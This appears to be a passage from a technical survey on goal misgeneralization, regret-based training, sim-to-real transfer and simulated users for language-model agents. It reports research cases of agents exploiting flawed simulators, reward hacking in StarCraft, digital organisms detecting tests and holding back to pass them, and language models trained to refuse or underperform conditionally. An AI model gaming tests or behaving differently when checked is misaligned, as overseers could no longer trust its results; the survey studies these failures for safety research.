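They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as "go to the corner" instead of "get the cheese". A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best true value, where values lie between 0 and 1. A fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

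The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average value. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best true value. The proof is the ε/q argument again. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1 percent of levels and training stops within 2 percent of the best, training may produce this mouse. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and whether it happens depends on which goals the learning algorithm tends to pick up first.

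The second theorem concerns regret, the shortfall from the best value possible in the same level. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its value is within ε of the best possible under *any* mix of deployment levels. This follows because one policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. The trained policy therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in every mix.

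The second theorem nearly restates its premise, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Keeping regret within ε on every level is also much harder than keeping average regret within ε. To guarantee regret of at most 0.1 on levels that make up one in a thousand, ordinary training would have to bring average regret down to 0.0001. The practical question is whether choosing levels differently can meet the harder target with less training.

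Unsupervised environment design tries to do this through a game between an agent, which learns to score well, and an adversary, which picks training levels. Domain randomization, the usual method, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case in which the adversary assigns every level the same value. If the adversary looks for high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, it will keep moving the cheese away from the corner for as long as the mouse keeps going there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains why such an adversary avoids useless levels. Regret is low on levels that are too easy, because the agent already does about as well as possible, and on unsolvable levels, because no agent could do better.

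### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three mazes of 13 by 13 squares. They varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, included 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
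| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Agents trained by domain randomization did badly on distinguishing levels when those levels were rarer than this. They still did well on ordinary levels, and in the two cheese worlds reached the corner or the dish efficiently, so they had not simply failed to learn.

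Two regret-based methods did better in most cases. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of the 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and trains only on those. ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting position but couldn't move the cheese away from the corner, so it could make more of the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere only by altering ones already in the store.

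Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the experimenters tried two. The practical estimate is the agent's highest score so far in a level minus its current average. The other uses the best possible score instead, which a program can calculate for such simple mazes but not for most real tasks.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some did at lower rates, while domain randomization needed 10 percent. ACCEL with the true best scores was robust in all three worlds at every rate above zero. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a full run of domain randomization in the cheese worlds would include only about 16 distinguishing levels out of 1.6 million, so amplifying them clearly matters.

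The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The agent seldom got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate didn't reflect how much better it could have done. For example, if an agent has never opened more than one of three chests and opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, but its true regret is about 2 points. ACCEL's extra flexibility then let the adversary move further from the levels that mattered.

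Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, confirm that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels and propose one that outperforms them, with the aim of improving general performance. Another recent approach prioritizes levels that the agent solves only some of the time, but it could have the same weakness as ACCEL's practical estimate. If a mouse never finds cheese outside the corner, it never solves the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels would get no priority.

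Further experiments show that the thresholds in the table depend on how the agents observe the objects and how long they train. The agents saw six copies of the dish but only one of the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization became fairly robust at low rates. Longer training also helped a little. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization slowly stopped failing, as one would expect if more training reduces ε. At lower rates, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. These counts include only the steps used to update the agent. The regret-based runs took about twice as long overall because they also played levels to estimate regret.

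None of the trained agents shows that the second theorem holds in practice. When the experimenters fixed one maze and tried 122 cheese positions, some agents failed at certain positions, including some trained with regret-based methods.

### Why worst-case value can fail

Maximizing the worst-case value, as robust MDPs do, can be less safe than minimizing the largest regret. Suppose walls completely surround the cheese in one level, while in another the mouse can reach it for a value of 0.9. No policy can reach the cheese in the first level, so the worst-case value is the same whether or not the mouse reaches it in the second.

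| Policy | Value, cheese walled off | Value, cheese reachable | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Going to the corner and going to the cheese have the same worst value, because neither policy can get past the walls. Only regret distinguishes them. The same problem arises without impossible levels. If the best achievable value in the hard level were 0.3, an agent that got 0.3 there would not improve its worst value by getting more than 0.3 in the easy level.

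An exact robust planner would still go to the cheese, because it maximizes the worst-case value of every state, including those in the easier level. A learning agent that optimizes only its worst score has no incentive to improve its other scores.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the adversaries to look for low scores instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the adversaries filled about 80 percent of their stores with unsolvable mazes at most values of α, although only about 18 percent of the ordinary levels were unsolvable. The agents then failed even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely earned a reward to learn from.

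Minimizing regret loses its advantage when the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose the hospital robot knows that the slip risk is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5 but can't tell which. The corridor is worth 8.09 at the lower risk and −2.51 at the higher, and the detour is worth 6.63 either way. A robot that maximizes its worst-case value takes the detour every evening. Because always taking the detour could forgo 1.46 points, a robot that minimizes its largest expected regret takes the possibly wet corridor on about 14 percent of evenings, which most people would not call robust behavior.

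Hidden differences also weaken the theorem, because the smallest achievable regret may no longer be zero. If cheese lies behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below half the cheese's value. A policy can then lose that much in an unrelated, easy level without raising its maximum regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall because the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve. They propose a stricter criterion and a training method, ReMiDi, that continues to improve the agent on the other levels.

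Even when regret is measurable, it doesn't indicate how serious a failure is. A robot that scores 0 where 50 was possible has the same regret as one that scores −50 where 0 was possible, but only the second leaves the hospital worse off than having no robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this objection to theories that measure performance against the optimum. They use two other reference points. The *baseline value* is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is what a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is at most

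baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)

In the example gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had gained. By this measure, the mouse that ignores the cheese does no harm, because it scores 0, the same as if nobody had put it in the maze. In the experiments, agents competently pursue the wrong goal, but they only miss a reward.

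### What the guarantee takes for granted

Regret-based training doesn't require the designer to know the proxy goal, but it needs access to levels that expose it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed all distinguishing levels from training, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to amplify. ACCEL succeeded when its edits could move the cheese. Similarly, the hospital robot's simulator must be able to put people in the corridor. Otherwise, the adversary can't produce levels that show the robot driving too fast around them.

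The reward must also be right in those levels. This is easy to arrange for cheese, but designers are least likely to have checked their reward in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in those situations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a step toward this by training policies against a whole set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. A reward could still be badly wrong in one situation in a thousand without much affecting its overall correlation.

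For some goals, designers can't score the levels that would distinguish an agent with the intended goal from one without it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a weather-reporting AI that answers questions from a set of measurements. Its developers can check what it reports about temperature but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. An honest agent gives its own best guess, while another agent might give whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training, both agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent.

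A regret-maximizing adversary would not help, because both agents have zero regret in every level that the developers can score correctly. Training therefore cannot guarantee an honest agent, but the result does not show how often it would produce one anyway.

### Experiments from 2026

If experimenters could predict which wrong goals an agent is likely to learn, they would know which training levels to add. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes where the goal was an object such as a red cross. They trained 108 agents, most of them on one object and then on another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects.

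The agents chose consistently enough that a single score for each object could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. These predictions were right for about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The goal an agent learned in the first stage still influenced it after the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone.

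Shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, favouring colour over shape. So it would be risky to assume that a rule about which wrong goals an agent is likely to learn in one setting holds in another, even when both are mazes.

Another way to find a wrong goal is to use policies that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policies are small decision trees. In a gridworld where the goal and the lava never moved, the learned tree solved that layout but contained no general rule for finding the goal. A designer could see this by reading the tree, without building test levels, but a tree small enough to read could not control most useful systems.

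In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced the same kind of failure in language models. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. As "Alice", it answered correctly when the question had label A and refused when it had label B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. After this training, the model used each name about half the time.

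The experimenters then trained the model by reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on label B, although the questions were identical. Models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

A short mathematical argument explains the result. If a model is a mixture of fixed policies and training adjusts only their weights, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward in training shrinks to zero. Among the policies that earn the maximum, training widens the lead of whichever started with the most weight. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward in training, so an early preference for going right could decide the outcome.

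Barzdukas and colleagues built the refusals into the model themselves, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such policies. It does show that a perfect record on training tasks can't rule them out. An adversary that could change the label would have found the failure immediately.

That remedy is harder to apply to another of their models, which treated questions differently depending on the year attached to them. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 tasks. Developers can write next year's date on a question, but they can't include next year's events, so a capable model might be able to tell it from a question really written that year.

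Methods for choosing language models' training tasks exist but have other aims. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "minimax regret" in a different sense. It aims to minimize the model's worst loss across several data sources, and defines regret as the remaining gap between that loss and the lowest achievable worst loss. This is closer to maximizing worst-case value, so a source full of unanswerable questions might dominate training as the walled-off cheese did.

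*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) aims to make a model more capable by giving it a summary of its own failures after each training stage and having it propose the next training environment. The method could correct a wrong goal only if that goal had already caused failures in the validation tasks. If every validation level had its coin at the far right, the summary would contain no sign of the wrong goal.

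## Transfer experiments: from simulators to robots and real games

In the maze experiments, the researchers built both the training and test levels, whereas people who train robots control only the training environment. They use a simulator because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break, and then run the policy on a robot whose friction, delays and wear nobody has fully measured. The resulting difference in behaviour or performance is called the sim-to-real gap. The task and its reward usually stay the same, so comparing the policy's scores in simulation and on the robot measures the gap directly.

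### Learning Doom inside a neural network

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent, which earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the task. The experiment had five steps:

1. A program that chose its actions at random played the real game 10,000 times.
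2. One neural network learned to compress each image from these games into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the agent would die, from the current numbers, the action and its own memory of earlier steps.
4. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a controller that survived as long as possible in the game this second network generated.
5. Ha and Schmidhuber ran the controller in the real game.

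In early attempts, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in some runs. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. No player can do this in the real game, so this is model exploitation. The controller received the second network's memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

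To make such tricks harder, they adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws from the network's predictions.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

The agent that scored highest in the model scored lowest in the real game. At a temperature of 0.10 (the top row), the model's monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the search did not favor ones that could dodge. The top row is therefore not really a case of an agent exploiting its model.

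At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to find that this temperature was best, so the method still depended on real data. Scores also varied much more between runs at 1.15 than at 1.30, with a spread of 556 compared with 139. A designer who cared most about avoiding early deaths might reasonably have chosen the 1.30 agent despite its lower average score.

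### Free energy from physics engines

Most simulators are hand-written, and these have errors too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by repeatedly copying and altering the ones that score best.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion in time steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures exploited this by twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells, which sank slightly into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, which gave them the energy to vibrate across the ground.

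In a more worrying case from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a controller to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and he got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The controllers braked so hard that the number representing the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Nobody built these creatures or installed this controller, so there are no real-world scores to compare, but the damage would depend on what the exploited action does in reality. The twitching swimmer would presumably get nowhere in a real pool. Like the Doom agent, it would simply fail to transfer, because its trick would stop working and no useful skill would remain. The braking controller would also fail to transfer, but it would keep applying enormous force and break a real aircraft. Destroying the aircraft isn't its goal, so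 this failure is closer to the robot's mistake about the wet floor than to a wrong goal.

Exploits look more like alignment failures when the flawed environment is also the one where the agent's behaviour matters. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes two such cases. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents that were supposed to learn to fight left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

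In both cases the trick kept working and the agents competently did something their designers did not want, which makes these alignment failures, though harmless ones.

Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but their classification depends partly on how the flaw is repaired. The StarCraft researchers changed what happened at the boundary. If they had instead penalized the agents for crossing it, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as reward hacking. The StarCraft researchers had taken the agents' rising rewards as progress, and either repair was possible only because someone had watched the agents play.

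### Domain randomization

Domain randomization, the usual training method in the maze experiments, was also an early remedy for the sim-to-real gap. Roboticists randomize the simulator's settings instead of mazes, hoping that reality will resemble one more version of the simulator.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomization to train a network to locate objects on a table. The training images were all simulated, with random lighting, camera positions and deliberately unrealistic textures. On 480 real photographs, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. The experiment varied the robot's visual input but not the dynamics.

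*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to dynamics. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and the reward depended only on whether the puck was within 7 cm of the target. At the start of each training episode, the program drew new values for 95 settings, including masses, friction and delays. Peng and colleagues made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm.

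| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last 8 steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The simulation tests used random settings, which is why the policy trained without randomization did badly even in simulation. There were few real trials, but the difference between 0 and 67 percent is too large to be luck.

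Memory helped because the policy could use the puck's response to earlier pushes to adjust to its weight and friction. Similarly, the robot with one broken lift did better by remembering which lift had worked. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, the policy with memory still succeeded 91 percent of the time.

They also tried leaving some settings fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64 percent with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48 percent with fixed puck friction, 29 percent with a fixed delay between actions and 25 percent without sensor noise. An engineer might well have randomized mass and friction but forgotten about delay and sensor noise.

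OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated part of this work. In automatic domain randomization, training starts with a single simulated environment and widens the ranges of the randomized simulation parameters as the policy improves. The researchers first compared policies on the simpler task of turning a block to one requested orientation after another. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

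| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies were almost equally good in simulation, but on the robot one averaged about five times as many successes as the other. A developer with only the simulated scores would have slightly preferred the policy that did worse on the robot. Each robot average comes from just ten trials. Only the first two policies make a fair comparison, because the third also had more computing power.

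The robot hand and the simulator also changed during the project, which presumably explains why a policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in earlier work got only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again. Without randomization, the vision network that tracked the cube misjudged its orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The best policy fully solved the Rubik's cube in 20 percent of trials and completed half of a solution in 60 percent.

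### An average is not a worst case

Domain randomization and robust MDPs both replace one set of dynamics with many, but they have different objectives. If ξ stands for the simulator's settings and P_ξ for the resulting dynamics, the two objectives are:

randomization: max over π of E[ V(π, P_ξ) ], with ξ drawn from a fixed distribution
robust MDP: max over π of [ min over ξ of V(π, P_ξ) ]

Suppose the hospital's engineers think the slip risk on the mopped floor is between 0 and 5 percent, and they draw it uniformly from that range for each training run. If the robot can't detect how slippery the floor is, it learns to cross the wet floor, because the corridor is worth 6.8 points on average and the detour is worth 6.6. A robust planner with the same range values the corridor at its worst case, 5.5 points, so it takes the detour. Randomization protects against a danger only if the danger is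 common enough in training, or bad enough, to change which option is best on average.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get closer to the worst case by training a second agent, the adversary, to push the simulated robot in ways that lowered its score. They alternated between improving the robot against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot. They reasoned that many errors in a simulator act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion.

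The adversary acts as nature in a robust MDP. It chooses a force in each state without seeing the robot's action, so the corresponding uncertainty set is s-rectangular. The largest force it can apply acts as the radius of the set. The method reduces to ordinary training if this limit is zero, and the robot can't do the task if it is too high.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with and without an adversary on each of five simulated tasks. When tested without the adversary, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best policy trained without one on two tasks, with 5,444 against 5,093 for a running "half-cheetah" and 5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker. It scored slightly lower on two others and the same on the fifth. When the experimenters changed the robots' masses or the friction, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their score. But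 all these tests used the same simulator with different settings, so they don't measure the gap between simulation and real robots.

The result is also only an approximate worst case, because the adversary is itself a neural network that may miss the most harmful disturbance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the exact solution is typically hard to find with such networks. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, warns that the adversary may stop improving, so that the robot becomes good at resisting one weak opponent. To prevent this, it gives the adversary its own reward for making the robot fail in unsafe ways. A robot trained against a weak adversary could pass every test against that adversary and still have no worst-case guarantee, even for the forces its designers had in mind.

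### Recent comparisons

Researchers usually test robust methods on tasks of their own choosing, which makes the methods hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark of more than sixty tasks, in which a program can disturb the agent's observations, its actions, or the environment.

One robust method, OMPO, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied, or when a hopping robot's torso and foot changed length, than when everything stayed fixed. In two robot-arm tasks, including opening a door whose distance and handle height changed together, the RSC method performed better than ATLA and DBC. ATLA was designed to withstand disturbed observations, so its weaker result suggests that protection against one kind of error may not carry over to another.

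These results are weaker evidence of failure than they look, because part of the drop in score under strong wind may come from a drop in the best score any policy could get. Gu and colleagues don't report regret, the gap between a policy's score and that best score, which would show how much of the drop is due to the policy. More encouragingly, one method in their comparison of safety-focused methods did better when it trained with disturbances than without them.

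*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares randomization with its main alternative, system identification, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. The task was to control a pendulum, and a second simulator stood in for reality. Its pendulum had a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

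| How the training simulator was set | Score on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess | −771 |
| Random values from a wide range that includes the truth | −749 |
| Estimate from 5 measured runs | about −420 |
| Estimate from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Ten measured runs closed almost the whole gap, while randomizing over a range that contained the true values made no significant difference. Adding 50 percent random variation around a measured estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. The estimates didn't have to be very accurate. Their average error was still 0.64 after 50 runs, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Rizvi and Tomar attribute the remaining error to sensor noise and the finite grid of values they searched.

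Randomization took Peng and colleagues from 0 to 67 percent but failed in the pendulum study. One reason is that the study's setup favoured measurement. Only the pendulum's mass and length were unknown, and the right values made the simulator exactly correct. A real robot has loose gears, delays and contacts that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this and cite two earlier studies in which matching the dynamics exactly was not the best approach, or adding random forces was competitive with adapting to the real system. Lack of memory may be another reason. They used a standard learning algorithm whose policies normally have no memory, and a policy that can't identify which pendulum it is controlling must compromise between all of them. They also note that training may have been too short for the widest ranges. Randomization did help when the initial guess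 was further from the truth and there were no measurements.

Many roboticists now use both methods. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), which trains a robot hand to handle objects, first sent wave-like commands to each joint of the real robot and adjusted the simulated joints until they responded the same way. It then randomized the dynamics, with wider ranges for the objects' mass and friction, which vary more than the joints do. This follows the same principle as making the uncertainty set larger where the model is more likely to be wrong.

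Another option is to include real data in training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains on both simulated data and human demonstrations with real robots. Across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, this raised the average success rate from 45 to 83 percent. The simulations did not have to copy the real scenes exactly, but the method needed enough simulated data, mixed with real data in a suitable proportion. According to the survey, automatic randomization can only vary the settings somebody selected, so a policy can adapt to a wide range of friction and still fail because nobody thought to vary delay.

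None of these studies compares adversarial training, randomization and measurement on the same physical robot. The evidence supports measuring what one can and randomizing the rest, but it doesn't show how much a true worst-case method would add. It may not add much, since Veeravalli and colleagues found that robust methods designed for discrete steps do poorly on systems that change continuously, as robots do.

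### Theoretical limits on the gap

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's simulated and real values can differ, but for most robots that limit is useless. The L1 error it uses depends only on how much the predicted and real distributions of next states overlap. If a simulator predicts that a puck will stop after exactly 10 cm and it always stops after 10.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so the error is 2, its maximum. It would be the same if the puck had flown off the table. With this error and any γ above one half, the lemma's limit is larger than any difference that could occur.

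Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Chen and coauthors that bounds the gap for domain randomization and gives conditions under which it can succeed without real data. But *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a cart, notes that all known bounds of this kind require, at a minimum, a finite number of actions. Most robots don't meet this requirement because they can apply any force within a range.

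A good average score in simulation guarantees little by itself. The settings drawn for an episode can count as part of its start state, so the earlier limit for rare start states applies. An average loss of ε allows a loss of up to ε/q in episodes with total probability q. Suppose Peng and colleagues' real arm lay in the middle half of the range for all 95 settings. If the draws were independent, all 95 would land in the middle half about once in 4 × 10²⁸ episodes. Training would therefore almost certainly never include such an episode, and ε/q would be far too large to be a useful limit. The policy transferred because the network generalized well from simulators that each differed from reality in some way, and nobody could have deduced from its average score that it would.

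### Wrong physics or a wrong goal

Transfer experiments can show that a fault lies in the dynamics. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the same reward and type of controller and changed only the model's temperature, which raised the score in the real game from 193 to 1,092. Peng and colleagues kept the same reward and memoryless network but randomized the simulator, and the arm began to move the puck to its target. Because the behaviour changed with the model, we need not suppose that the failed agents were pursuing anything other than survival or a puck on its target.

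They were also easy cases. A motion-capture system could check whether the puck had reached the target, the designers knew the physics except for some parameter values and small effects, and when a policy failed, the puck usually just missed. Successful transfer is weaker evidence about a policy's goal than about its skill. Peng and colleagues varied the target's position, but if the target had always been in the same corner, a policy that had learned to push everything into that corner would have transferred just as well. Success on the real arm would then have confirmed the policy's skill without testing its goal. Similarly, agents trained with coins in fixed places scored well until somebody moved the coins.

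Transfer may depend on a policy's ability to work out which environment it is in, which also makes its goals harder to test. The most successful pushing policy used its memory to do this. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved a similar ability in an experiment by Charles Ofria. He wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment, which is a kind of domain randomization. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced and removing any organism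 that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

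## Comparison studies: language-model agents and simulated users

Developers of language-model agents have much the same problem as roboticists, except that they often need to simulate a person. A language-model agent acts by writing messages and calling tools, which are programs such as search engines and booking systems. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated that one of their training runs needed about 4 million replies from users. No developer can get that many from people, so a second language model usually plays the user.

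### What the simulations stand in for

In a conversation between a language-model agent and a simulated user, the state is everything said and done so far, plus facts the agent can't see, such as what the user wants. The user's reply helps determine the next state, so a simulated user is part of the transition dynamics, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. A simulated tool, such as an invented flight database that returns search results and records bookings, is also part of the dynamics. The user's goal and opening message belong to the start-state distribution. If the simulated user rates the agent afterwards and training uses that rating, the simulated user is also part of the reward.

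A text world model can simulate any of these dynamics. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines it as a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the result as text, such as a webpage, a tool's output or a user's reply. Some text world models are language models that predict the result directly, while others are programs that a language model has written. A program gives repeatable results that people can check, but its rules must be expressible in code, which is easier for a refund policy than for an annoyed customer's behavior.

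### Real customers on τ-bench

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The customer has a written goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent must follow company policy. At the end, a program gives a reward of 1 if the company's database is in the expected state and 0 otherwise.

A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the same role. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Since the tasks, tools and agent stayed the same, the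 difference must come from how the customers behaved.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also volunteered information that people gave only when asked. In one task, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o took three.

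Zhou and colleagues combine these differences into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE) ] / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator matches people in communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. If people show a behaviour at rate h and the simulator shows it at rate m, the match is 100 × 2 min(m, h)/(m + h). For GPT-4o's polite phrases, this is about 48. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty.

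The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with each other gave 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

The index combines qualities that don't always go together. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but its calibration error was 0.096, not much worse than the 0.081 between groups of people. A developer who only wants to predict success rates should probably rely more on the calibration error than on the index.

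The human customers were playing a role too, with no money or travel plans at stake, and they all lived in the United States. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their part badly. This may have removed some of the most awkward customers, in which case the true gap would be larger.

### Simulated ratings and automatic rewards

People and language models also filled in the same survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55 percent of the scale for how human-like it seemed and by 18 percent for its overall performance. It rated task success slightly lower than people did, although Zhou and colleagues call simulated feedback "uniformly more positive".

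The automatic reward also matched people's judgments poorly. When the reward was 0, meaning failure, people still judged the task successful 70.6 percent of the time. When it was 1, meaning success, they judged the task unsuccessful or only partly successful 33 percent of the time. They were therefore about equally likely to report success in both cases.

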